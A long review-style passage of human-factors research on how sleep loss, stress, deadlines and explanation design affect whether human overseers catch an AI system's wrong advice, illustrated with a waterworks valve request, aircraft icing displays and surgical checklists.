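The clearest evidence that sleep loss increases deference comes from a study of human advice. In *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016) asked 96 students to estimate the distances between European cities. The students had been randomly assigned to stay awake for 24 hours (46 students) or sleep normally (50 students). After making each estimate, they saw another, supposedly from an earlier participant, and could then change their own.

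The researchers measured deference by how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

If someone first estimates 400 km, sees advice of 500 km and settles on 450 km, the weight given to the advice is 50 ÷ 100, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely.

The sleepless students gave advice an average weight of 43%, compared with 34% among the rested students. There were two advisers, one supposedly ranked 7th out of 100 for accuracy and the other 52nd, and the difference was larger for the lower-ranked one. The sleepless students gave the mediocre adviser a weight of 34%, compared with 22% among the rested students. For the good adviser, the weights were 53% and 47%, a difference that could be due to chance. The students knew both ranks and saw which adviser each estimate came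 from, so they are very unlikely to have confused the two.

Some of this extra deference was sensible. The sleepless students' first estimates were off by 52% on average, against 46% for the rested students, though this difference could be due to chance. The good adviser was off by 16%, and with that advice the sleepless students ended up as accurate as the rested ones. But the mediocre adviser was off by 55%, no better than the sleepless students on their own, and these students had little to gain from moving towards those estimates.

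Applying this to AI systems is an inference, since people may treat a machine's advice differently from a stranger's. The more important difference from the Berlin experiment is that the students had no map, so they could trust the adviser or themselves but couldn't verify anything. Both results would make sense if tired people know that their own judgement is poor, and so check the evidence when they can and rely on advice when they can't. No experiment has yet tested this by giving the same tired people advice with and without a way to check it.

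Häusser and colleagues did not measure confidence, but they cite earlier studies in which sleep-deprived people's confidence fell along with their performance. Lower confidence would explain why they seek support. But confidence may not always fall with performance, since the sonar operators grew more confident specifically in their wrong answers.

### Stress and short deadlines

There is less evidence on stress, and most of it is weaker. *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction* (Yang, Zhu and Rau, 2026) divided 36 people into three groups. Each group read about a mild, moderate or severe COVID-19 emergency, and participants imagined themselves in it for three minutes. They then planned a day in quarantine, stocked supplies for themselves and stocked supplies for a group. After each choice, an AI adviser made a recommendation, and they could switch to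 it.

The most stressed group reported less trust in the adviser than the least stressed group, with average scores of 3.69 and 4.66 out of 7, but the groups did not differ significantly in how often they switched to its recommendation. When choosing supplies for a group, the most stressed people switched more often, 55% of the time compared with 30% for the least stressed. With 12 people in each group, this difference could be chance. However, six of the most stressed participants said afterwards that they had relied on the adviser more when other people's welfare was at stake, and one explained that they had felt unsure of themselves.

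This result fits the idea that people defer when they doubt their own judgement, even if they don't much trust the adviser. It can't show over-reliance, because none of the choices had a right answer. Imagining a quarantine is also much less stressful than hearing a chlorine alarm.

*Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, by McGuire and Bernkopf, used a stronger method. It randomly assigned people to take the Trier Social Stress Test or not, and to receive a money incentive or not. Participants then tried to learn a pattern while a reliable and an unreliable AI partner took turns advising them. Stress and the incentive both affected how people relied on the reliable partner, the incentive more strongly. Neither made much difference with the unreliable one.

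People took longer to reject advice than to accept it, particularly when it came from the reliable partner. People who were both stressed and motivated decided most slowly. McGuire and Bernkopf interpret the delay as a sign of more careful thinking before going against a usually reliable partner. If so, stressed people with a reason to care don't just take the quickest option. It also means an overseer with a short deadline may run out of time just as they are about to disagree.

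Short deadlines seem to do more harm than stress alone, though not in every experiment. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 Belgian military cadets and officers to act as drone operators and decide whether to attack. They had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide, with or without an AI recommendation. In some scenarios an attack was clearly right or clearly wrong, and in others it would kill enemies but endanger civilians or infrastructure.

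The kind of scenario affected how often participants attacked, but the deadline and the AI recommendation had no significant effect. Participants attacked 96% of the time when attacking was clearly right, 2% when it was clearly wrong and 60% in the dilemmas. However, they felt slightly less responsible with AI advice (69 against 75 on a scale from −100 to 100) and with the shorter deadline (71 against 73).

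Salatino and colleagues suggest that the loss of felt responsibility under time pressure may reflect over-reliance. Their results don't establish this, because they analysed how often participants attacked, not how often participants followed wrong advice. Felt responsibility could still matter over a longer period, because an overseer who feels that a decision belongs partly to the system may have less reason to check it independently.

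Two other experiments they describe did measure errors. When people had 12 seconds instead of 25 to accept or reject advice on which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission, they caught fewer of the system's mistakes. In a luggage-screening task, people did worse with 4.5 seconds per X-ray than with 9, whether or not they had an automated aid, and they agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. Both experiments tested time pressure directly, but the participants were not otherwise impaired. The results suggest that a deadline can prevent people from checking advice even when they want to.

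### What could reconcile the results

In one experiment, tired people followed wrong advice less often than rested people. In two others they followed it about as often, and in a fourth they gave more weight to mediocre advice. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since all the groups were small. But the experiments also differed in ways that could plausibly change how people respond to impairment.

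| Experiment | Impairment | Could people check the advice? | Reliance on wrong or poor advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, 2011 | More than 20 hours awake | Yes, after thorough training | Fell |
| Clegg and colleagues | Working at 5 a.m. | Yes, after brief training | No measurable difference |
| Smith and colleagues | About 24 hours awake | Yes, as trained operators | No clear change |
| Häusser and colleagues | 24 hours awake | No | Rose |

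Workload may affect whether impaired people defer more to automated advice. Parasuraman and Manzey linked complacency to competing tasks, and the Berlin team suspect that their result may hold only when people are not very busy. A tired operator with one valve request might check it carefully, then stop checking when a chlorine alarm and two phone calls arrive. But Jovchevski and colleagues point to evidence that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, such as reading medical scans.

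Warnings may matter as much. The students in Berlin had heard shortly before their first session that the aid could be wrong, but many overseers will have had such a warning months ago, followed by thousands of good recommendations. Manzey and colleagues report that people were more likely to accept diagnoses unchecked if they had never seen the aid fail in training, and that a failure affected their behaviour more than a run of successes. An occasional planted error might therefore keep overseers more alert than a written warning. But the people in that research were rested, so it is uncertain how long the effect would last through a night shift.

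Motivation could also explain some of the extra care. A night in a laboratory is unusual, with researchers watching and a payment at the end (€150 for each of the Berlin students). People may manage a special effort for one night that they could not repeat on every shift. This is more plausible because the money incentive in McGuire and Bernkopf's experiment had a strong effect.

People also seem to need to notice that something is wrong before they can compensate. The Berlin students rated themselves much sleepier at night (4.67 on a seven-point scale) than by day (2.44), so they had a reason to be careful. People who have had many short nights, or who are low on oxygen, may not notice their impairment and so might not compensate. If so, an overseer who feels fine after ten short nights may be more dangerous than one who is obviously struggling after a single sleepless night.

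At some level of impairment, extra effort must stop helping. The students who reacted 16 milliseconds more slowly still had plenty of capacity to redirect. Someone who has been awake for 62 hours, or who had a concussion an hour ago, may want to check the advice but forget what they were checking. To find where extra effort stops helping, researchers would need to plant errors at several points during a longer period awake, because one wrong diagnosis on one night isn't enough.

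## How long an explanation should be and when it helps at all

An explanation helps an overseer catch mistakes mainly by making the advice quicker to check. If checking the advice with the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, people tend to accept wrong advice about as often as they would without the explanation. A fluent written argument can make them accept wrong advice more often. Shortening an explanation therefore helps only if the overseer can still use it to check the advice.

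Researchers have tested explanations on people who were short of time, at risk of losing money or working on hard problems. None of the experiments below deprived participants of sleep, frightened them or injured them, so we can only infer how the results apply to impaired overseers.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice. A person who receives advice can do the task alone, check the advice, or accept it unchecked. Accepting it unchecked takes almost no effort but sometimes leads to a mistake. People weigh these options, often without realising it, so an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking the best option.

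In a simple version of this account, an overseer has reason to check when both of these are true:

cost of checking < cost of doing the task alone

cost of checking < chance that the advice is wrong × cost of accepting wrong advice

The overseer estimates the costs and the chance, and the formula assumes that a check always finds the mistake. If a task is so easy that people would do it themselves anyway, an explanation may save them effort, but it can't reduce over-reliance much.

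Fatigue or a deadline can reverse the choice. Suppose the valve operator believes that 5% of requests are wrong and that approving a wrong one would mean a loss of 200 points, on an invented scale that covers effort, time and damage. Accepting a request unchecked then means an average loss of 10 points.

| Situation | Work it out alone | Check with the explanation | Accept unchecked | Cheapest choice |
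|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, no hurry | 30 | 6 | 10 | Check |
| Awake for 20 hours, so effort costs double | 60 | 12 | 10 | Accept |
| Rested, but each minute costs 3 extra points | 60 | 12 | 10 | Accept |
| Awake for 20 hours, with a simpler check | 60 | 8 | 10 | Check |

The hurried operator needs ten minutes to work out the answer alone and two minutes to check the system's answer. The tired operator trusts the system no more than before and cares just as much about the town's water, but checking now feels like twice the effort, which is more than it seems to be worth. Simplifying the check makes it worthwhile again. The doubling is invented for this example, although sleep loss does make people less willing to spend mental effort.

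Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five online studies with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The drawn path made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50 it reduced over-reliance, as the account predicts, because following a line is much easier than solving a maze of that size alone. Other people got the path in words ("left, up, right" and so on) and accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who got no explanation. Tracing the words on the maze step by step saved them little effort. Raising the payment for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance, since it made mistakes more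 expensive.

In one small exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. Such a display would be hard to build for most real tasks, because a system that could detect its own illegal step would normally avoid taking it. But a separate rule can sometimes serve the same purpose. For example, the waterworks software could flag any request that depends on a sensor serviced in the past two hours, regardless of the AI model's output.

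The cost-benefit account can also explain almost any result after the fact. In the Berlin experiment, students who had been awake for more than 20 hours checked more than they did during the day, which seems to contradict the table. A defender could reply that checking had the added benefit of helping them stay awake. To make a prediction, researchers would have to measure the effort and benefits of checking beforehand. Vasconcelos and colleagues did something like this with 76 people, who put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes. Repeating that measurement after a sleepless night would show whether fatigue makes checking take as much effort as the table assumes.

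### Explanations under time pressure

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people to prescribe medicines for imaginary sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but poorer one 20% of the time, and a wrong one the other 20%. Its explanation for each recommendation was an intermediate symptom that led to the medicine, and people could check this quickly.

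In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without timers on the screen. One timer allowed 60 seconds for each alien, although people could still answer after it ran out. Some people saw the advice together with the puzzle. Others had to answer first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. An acceptable but poorer medicine earned half marks. The arrows in the table go from results without timers to results with them.

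| Condition | Wrong or poorer advice followed | Seconds per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 86 → 44 | 66% → 51% |
| Advice first | 41% → 59% | 76 → 41 | 77% → 74% |
| Answer first | 36% → 44% | 79 → 55 | 79% → 76% |

When timed, people who saw the advice first followed much more of the bad advice, even though they could easily check the explanation. Their scores hardly dropped, because most of the advice was good and following it saved time. An average score can therefore stay nearly the same while people catch fewer errors, which is a problem if a missed error could contaminate a town's water.

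Everyone who received advice also received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations limited the extra over-reliance or added to it.

In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes. Over-reliance did not rise significantly when the timers were on, apparently because people who had worked with timers kept hurrying once the timers were gone. If overseers do the same, a longer deadline for one important request may not slow them down after a night of short deadlines.

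Swaroop and colleagues also explored adapting the type of help to the person. People who often followed bad advice in the first ten minutes tended to keep doing so in the next ten, but personality questionnaires did not reliably identify them in advance. On hard, timed puzzles, these people scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. People who followed bad advice less often were about equally accurate either way, and faster when the advice came first. A system could therefore require an answer first only from people who often follow bad advice, and only on hard cases.

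That idea still needs a proper test, because the researchers made the comparison by dividing up data they had already collected and did not build a system that adapts. Switching between types of help may also have side effects. Without timers, people followed more bad advice in the advice-first format when they saw it only some of the time than when they always saw it. A habit that stays stable for 20 minutes may not last through a night shift, because the operator's functional state can change.

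*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) compared AI advice with and without explanations. The 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do little better than guessing. They gave an answer, saw the AI system's verdict, which was wrong for half of the reviews, and could then change their answer. One group saw only the verdict, another also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it, and a third also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT.

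Everyone worked under three kinds of pressure. In the mildest, they earned 50 cents for each correct answer. In another, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one. In the third, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

Under the mildest pressure, ChatGPT's explanations helped people accept right advice and resist wrong advice, but this benefit disappeared under both stronger kinds of pressure. Highlighted words worked somewhat better when people could lose money, but not when they had a time limit. With the time limit, people who saw either kind of explanation got worse at accepting right advice and at resisting wrong advice. They used only about 20 of their 30 seconds, so the limit seems to have made them rush more than necessary. The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer but had little effect on accuracy.

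The separate findings for each combination are shaky. In Haduong and Smith's statistical models, the kind of pressure predicted overall accuracy but not how well people accepted right advice or resisted wrong advice. ChatGPT could also produce an explanation for either verdict on the same review, so its explanations were poor evidence of whether the verdict was right. Short deadlines hurt performance, and adding an explanation did not reliably prevent this. Of the study's results, this one fits best with the alien experiment.

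### Explanations for hard decisions

Hard tasks can also strain people. *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues, 2024) measured this strain with EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The study analysed data from 34 people who identified objects in noisy pictures. Each person had six seconds to answer alone, then saw an AI system's answer and could switch to it. The system was right 80% of the time. In half of the trials, people also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the picture that most influenced the system's answer.

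When the EEG indicated high workload, people's odds of resisting wrong advice were about a tenth of what they were at low workload. For example, someone who resisted 90% of wrong advice on easy pictures would resist about 48% on hard ones. People with AI advice were more accurate than either people or the system alone on easy pictures, but less accurate than the system alone on hard ones.

The heatmaps made no significant difference at either level of workload. With 34 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The paper also gives identical figures for two different tests of the heatmaps, so at least one set is probably a copying error. But there is good reason to expect heatmaps to fail here, because the part of the picture that influenced the system can look sensible even when its answer is wrong. Highlighting that part does little to help someone check the answer.

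This also explains why the drawn paths helped on the hardest mazes but the heatmaps did not help on the hardest pictures. In both experiments, harder tasks took more effort to do alone, but only the path gave people an easier way to check. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites research that links over-reliance to harder tasks and to more elaborate explanations. An explanation for a hard case therefore has to make checking easier, not just add information.

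Zhang and colleagues varied the difficulty of the pictures, not people's tiredness. A tired operator might find an easy request hard and become less able to resist wrong advice, but this would need a separate test.

### Written reasons that persuade people

The clearest warning about written explanations comes from *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on how people screened entries for MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects on social problems. According to a UMass seminar announcement, 72 experts and 156 community screeners made 3,002 evaluations of 48 entries to a 2024 competition on health equity. Some worked without AI, some saw recommendations from GPT-4, and some saw the same recommendations with written reasons.

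In the latest results reported in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), AI recommendations alone improved people's decisions. Adding written reasons made people follow the recommendations more often, but their decisions were then no better than without AI. They became especially likely to follow recommendations to reject an entry, so they rejected more entries that an independent expert panel thought should advance. The researchers conclude that persuasive text was replacing people's own checks.

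An earlier version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025), describes this as happening under the high mental load of rapid screening. Load may well have contributed, but the experiment compared kinds of AI help rather than levels of load, so it can't show that the same reasons would have been harmless to people with more time.

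*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) also found that written explanations made people follow a language model's predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong, and had no significant effect on accuracy. The 320 participants predicted either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. All of them saw the model's prediction, and three-quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

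The three styles were similar in length, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether a shorter text would have been safer. It does suggest that written reasons take time. In an exploratory analysis, people may have responded more slowly after the more persuasive explanations, even though timing started only once the whole text had appeared.

AI explanations may hurt doctors' decisions too. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study of primary care physicians and laypeople in which explanations may sometimes have done more harm than good.

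These results suggest that if the waterworks system has no evidence for the operator to check, it may be safer to state the request and its consequences without arguing for closing the valve.

### Longer and shorter explanations

Longer explanations can also make people too confident. Steyvers and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), compared how confident language models were in their answers with how confident people were after reading the models' explanations. People were much worse than the models at judging how likely the answers were to be right. On multiple-choice questions, they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

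An operator who feels sure is probably less likely to fetch the hand-held meter than one who feels unsure, so a four-sentence explanation could discourage a check that the operator would have wanted to make after reading one sentence. The study did not include tired or stressed people, whose confidence may already be a poor guide to their mistakes.

Shorter explanations save time. *Less or More* (Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations that people could take in at a glance. The 44 participants watched 30-second first-person videos and imagined they were wearing the camera. A simulated smartwatch beside the video then recommended an action, such as opening an app, which they could accept or dismiss.

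The watch displayed no explanation, a passage of ordinary text, or a structured version with four short entries for the person's goal, activity, location and the object they were using. People responded fastest with no explanation, while the structured version added about 1.9 seconds and the ordinary text about 4.6. People also found the structured version less demanding to read, but many wanted the detail and natural wording of the ordinary text.

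When the structured explanation was always visible, people accepted about seven percentage points more recommendations than with ordinary text or no explanation. The researchers did not measure whether people made better decisions, so the increase could mean that they recognised more good recommendations or questioned fewer bad ones. The structured version also differed from the ordinary text in both layout and length, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference saved the time.

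Saving 2.7 seconds out of ten minutes hardly matters to the valve operator, but it would matter much more to someone handling hundreds of requests or someone with 15 seconds to answer. Before cutting useful evidence to save reading time, a designer should therefore know how long the overseer has.

There is also some weak evidence that detail can be stressful. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) tested 28 clinicians who made diagnoses from breast ultrasound images with AI help. The clinicians first saw only the system's diagnosis. Later versions added the probability of each diagnosis, then the location of the suspected tumour, and finally areas marked with high and low confidence.

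Reported stress on a five-point scale was 0.21 points higher with probabilities than with the diagnosis alone, 0.39 higher with the tumour's location and 0.21 higher with the most detailed version. Only the 0.39 increase was statistically significant. Stress was lower with the most detailed version than with the one before it, which would be unexpected if detail itself caused stress. Everyone also saw the versions in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the ratings.

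Rezaeian and colleagues say in their discussion that the most detailed version increased mental demand, but their results show no significant change, and average mental demand was slightly lower than with the diagnosis alone. The study is a reason to measure stress when adding detail, but it doesn't establish that shorter explanations are less stressful.

### The 27/9/3 rule

For crisis communication, Vincent Covello, who directs the Center for Risk Communication in New York, recommends that a message to people under stress contain at most 27 words, take at most nine seconds to say and make at most three points. This is known as the 27/9/3 rule.

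There is a reasonable case for keeping explanations short for stressed overseers. Covello (2015), in *Eight Implications for Effective Risk, Crisis, and Organizational Change Communications*, says that people who are fearful, stressed or upset typically have difficulty hearing, understanding and remembering information. The experiments on acute stress partly support this, since stress impaired working memory most clearly when people had to keep several things in mind. But an overseer can reread text that stays on a screen, and so has less to remember than someone listening to a spokesperson.

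The specific numbers come from news coverage. According to Covello's guidance on preparing messages for emergencies, the average quotation in print is 27 words long, the average broadcast sound bite lasts nine seconds, and journalists report an average of three messages. These figures may help a spokesperson avoid having a statement cut, but they don't show how much a stressed person can understand or use. The 27-word and nine-second limits are also nearly the same, because a person speaking at a brisk 180 words a minute says 27 words in nine seconds.

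A spokesperson usually wants the public to trust a message and act on it, while an overseer sometimes needs a reason to reject the AI's advice. Covello attributes as much as half of trust to caring, empathy and listening. A sympathetic tone might reassure residents after a chlorine leak, but it would not help the operator decide whether the sensor is wrong.

The rule can still be a useful drafting exercise. This explanation of the valve request takes 26 words:

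"Valve 4 closure was requested because the sensor reads cloudy. A technician cleaned the sensor at 2:05, so bubbles may be the cause. Check the hand meter at tap 4 before 3:50."

It gives the operator a reason for the request, a reason to doubt it and a way to check. But it does not mention that closing the valve could leave the tank low before the morning peak. The operator needs that fact to weigh the two risks, and reading it would take only a few seconds of the ten minutes, so it should be included even if the explanation then exceeds 27 words.

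A better limit would come from experiments with tired or stressed operators. Researchers could vary the length of the explanations, plant some errors, and count the errors the operators catch and the good requests they refuse. The best length would probably depend on the task and the deadline, so one limit is unlikely to suit every control room.

### Short text with detail on request

A common compromise, called layered or progressive disclosure, is to show a short explanation first and let people open the rest. Its supporters argue that too much information overloads people, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people may benefit from simplified explanations at first. A short first layer also leaves the overseer more time to check the evidence.

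The main objection is that tired people may never open the second layer. Opening it takes effort, and they can't know whether it's worth reading until they have read it. If the maintenance entry is behind a button marked "more details", an operator who sees a clear and plausible request has little reason to press it.

The smartwatch experiment included a similar version, which showed the explanation automatically when the system's confidence was low and otherwise hid it behind a button. Thirty of the 44 participants complained about the extra effort of using it, although 15 found it quick and easy. Participants were also less satisfied with the recommendations than when the structured explanation was always visible. They were rested and had only one button to press, so the effort may bother a tired operator even more.

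People may leave explanations closed for other reasons too. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which people acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. They often turned down the explanation for an AI system's risk ratings, although it might have exposed bias by race or gender. They were most likely to skip it when their bonuses depended on repayment. Because they may have been avoiding unwelcome information, the experiment is weak evidence about fatigue, but it shows that people don't always open an explanation that could be important.

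The Berlin experiment is the best evidence that tired people will make the effort to get more information. Its tired students kept opening the readings they needed, even though each one took a click. However, they had been thoroughly trained and recently warned about the aid, and each click led to evidence about the fault rather than more text defending the diagnosis. Tired overseers may open a second layer if they know exactly what it contains and why they need it.

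The safest design therefore puts anything that could change the decision in the first layer. For the valve request, this would include the recent sensor cleaning, the hand-held meter, the consequences of opening or closing the valve, and the deadline. The full sensor trace, similar past cases and technical information about the model could go in the second layer. An operator who never opened the second layer would know less about the system but could still discover that the request was wrong.

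However, the system may not be able to identify which fact could change the decision. If its model had identified bubbles as a likely cause, it might not have recommended closing the valve. Designers can partly avoid this problem by deciding in advance what kinds of information to always include in the first layer, such as recent maintenance on a relevant sensor, disagreement between instruments, and the quickest independent check. They can choose these by reviewing past errors and asking what would have exposed each one.

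The first layer can still become too long, because almost any fact could matter in some situation. One way to choose is to compare how long a line takes to read with how often it would change the operator's answer. An operator who handles 200 requests a month would spend ten minutes a month reading a line that takes three seconds. A line about recent sensor maintenance would be worth that time if it prevented even one serious mistake. The AI model's version number would take as long to read and would probably never change the operator's answer.

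Operators may stop noticing even a useful line if it appears on every request. An operator used to seeing "No recent maintenance" might not notice when the line changes. It would probably be better to show a maintenance line only when a technician has recently worked on the sensor, so that its appearance prompts the operator to look more carefully.

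## How to lay out an explanation for someone under strain

Experiments give some support for describing the situation instead of just recommending an action, updating the system's stated confidence as conditions change, and arranging emergency steps in a single sequence. Showing the evidence for and against a conclusion is sensible, but researchers have hardly tested it on its own. Presenting the same information as a chart instead of text has made no measurable difference to rested people.

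Designers often have to guess which layout will work. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025), a review of how systems present explanations, cites several studies showing that most work in the field relies on researchers' intuition about what a good explanation is. The most useful experiments come from flight simulators, operating theatres and warships, where professionals handled simulated emergencies. These professionals often had to act fast, but the experiments didn't test the effects of sleep loss or injury, or compare stressed people with calm ones. Any conclusion about impaired overseers is therefore an inference.

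### Describing the situation or recommending an action

Ice can make an aircraft's wing stall, which means it suddenly loses much of its lift. It can also stall the tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back that keeps the aircraft level. A pilot normally lowers the nose to recover from a wing stall and raises it to recover from a tailplane stall, so mistaking one for the other can make things worse.

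A computer that detects ice on an aircraft could show the pilot either a status display or a command display. A status display describes the problem, for example "ice on tailplane", and leaves the response to the pilot. A command display recommends the response, which saves the pilot a step but also removes a chance to notice that the diagnosis doesn't match what they feel through the controls.

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared status and command displays with 27 commercial pilots. Nine had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had neither. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. The wing was iced in eight approaches, the tailplane in eight and neither in four. The displays were right 70% of the time.

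*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), a project report that Sarter co-wrote, gives the stall rates. Pilots stalled 30% of the time without a display, 18% of the time when they had a display and it was right, and 89% of the time when it was wrong.

At those rates, pilots using a display that is right 70% of the time would stall in about 39% of cases (0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%), compared with 30% for pilots with no display. The display would have to be right about 83% of the time to match that 30%. This is a rough calculation, because pilots would probably treat a more reliable display differently.

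The stall rates combine both kinds of display, but Sarter and Schroeder also found that wrong information was especially harmful when it came as a command and when the pilot was unfamiliar with the type of icing. They concluded that status displays may be better for high-risk work unless the system is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues make an exception for problems that need an immediate response, where a command may be worth the risk of an occasional wrong action. By that reasoning, an AI should say "Leave now" if chlorine is leaking into the control room, but describe the situation if the overseer has ten minutes to answer a valve request.

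Pilots did worse with wrong information from either kind of display than with no display at all. The wording of a status message may therefore matter, though Sarter and Schroeder did not test this. If air bubbles are causing the high reading on filter 4, "the water is cloudy" is false. "The sensor reads cloudy" is still true, and it leaves room for the operator to question whether the sensor is working.

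Fatigue could strengthen the case for either display. A command saves mental effort, which matters more to someone who has been awake for 20 hours. But a trained pilot has practised the short step from "ice on tailplane" to the correct response, and sleep loss seems to impair such steps relatively little. If so, the tired pilot would gain little from the command and would still face the greater danger when it was wrong.

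### Confidence that changes with the situation

A pilot who knows that a system is right 70% of the time still doesn't know whether to believe it now. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display that addressed this problem. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid that detected icing. Half of them knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continual updates of its confidence in its own performance.

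The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working.

That last result is the most promising for tired overseers, since sleep-deprived people had great difficulty adapting when a rule they had learned reversed. But they also reacted less to being told they were wrong, so a falling number on a screen might have little effect on them. Giving the reason along with the number would probably be safer, as in "Confidence down from 87% to 40%: sensor recently cleaned." No one has tested this with people who have missed a night's sleep.

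Updating the confidence figure helps only if the figure falls when the system is likely to be wrong. The waterworks system calculates its 87% from the sensor trace, so bubbles that cause a false reading would leave the figure high. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that people need to readjust their reliance when a system's performance fluctuates or when it conflicts with other sources, but a steady 87% would give the operator no reason to do so.

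A high confidence figure may even discourage it, because people tend to follow advice shown with high confidence. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed decisions by 242 people in the loan experiment and a similar one on job applications, and found that a high figure nearly tripled the odds that people accepted correct advice.

### Step lists for emergencies

People in a crisis can forget steps they know well. Arriaga, Bader and colleagues (2013), in *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, put 17 operating-theatre teams through 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest and severe bleeding. Each team had checklists for half of its emergencies and worked from memory for the rest. The teams missed 6% of the critical steps with checklists and 23% without them.

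This is a large difference, and every team did better with the checklists. The teams knew when they had one, so some of the improvement could have come from trying harder. Still, this is some of the best evidence that a written layout can help skilled people during an emergency.

The trial measured whether teams carried out the right steps, not whether they would notice a wrong one, which is an overseer's main job. In the engine-fire experiment, an automated checklist led most pilots to shut down the wrong engine. The surgical checklists were safer partly because people had written them in advance for known emergencies. A waterworks could likewise write a fixed verification list for any cloudiness warning: look up the last sensor service, measure the water at the tap, enter the reading, then approve or refuse. If the AI system wrote a new list for each request, it could leave out the step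 that would expose its mistake.

Checklists can be linear, running straight down the page, or can branch according to the user's answers. *The effect of two cognitive aid designs on team functioning during intra-operative anaphylaxis emergencies* (Marshall, Sanderson and colleagues, 2016) compared the two designs. Twenty-four teams, each with a senior anaesthetist, a trainee and an assistant, handled three simulated cases of a severe allergic reaction during surgery. Each team had a linear checklist for one case, a branching checklist for another and no checklist for the third, in varying order. Teams worked together best with the linear checklist.

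One plausible reason is that people using a branching aid have to choose a path and remember where they are on it, which takes up working memory. The experiment gives designers a reason to try a linear list first. However, it measured teamwork, so it doesn't show that an operator alone at 3:40 a.m. would make fewer wrong decisions with one.

Some problems do branch. For example, the operator should refuse the request if the water at tap 4 is clear but approve it if the water is cloudy. A designer could put this branch at the end, or have the software ask for the meter reading and display only the next step. In flight simulators, pilots using similar interactive procedures on a screen finished sooner and made fewer errors than pilots using paper checklists, but they tended to react to each step without fully understanding the problem. An operator who sees only the next step may be poorly prepared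 for a fault that the procedure doesn't cover.

### Evidence for and against a conclusion

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacking fighter, killing everyone on board. The airliner had been in the air for only seven minutes. A year earlier, the commander of the USS Stark had wrongly judged that an approaching Iraqi jet was no threat, and it hit his ship with two missiles.

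The two disasters led the US Navy to set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996, *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*). A congressional investigation had suggested that emotional stress may have contributed to the shooting down of the airliner. The programme aimed to find out how stress affects tactical decisions and what might reduce its effects.

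Judging an unknown aircraft is difficult partly because most facts about it fit more than one explanation. Crews generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and one below 10,000 feet as a possible threat, but many aircraft fly between those altitudes. If a low-flying aircraft slows down, the pilot may be preparing to aim a weapon or may have an innocent reason. Hutchins and colleagues estimate that an officer with complete information would use about twelve such facts to judge an aircraft's identity and intent, often while watching several other aircraft.

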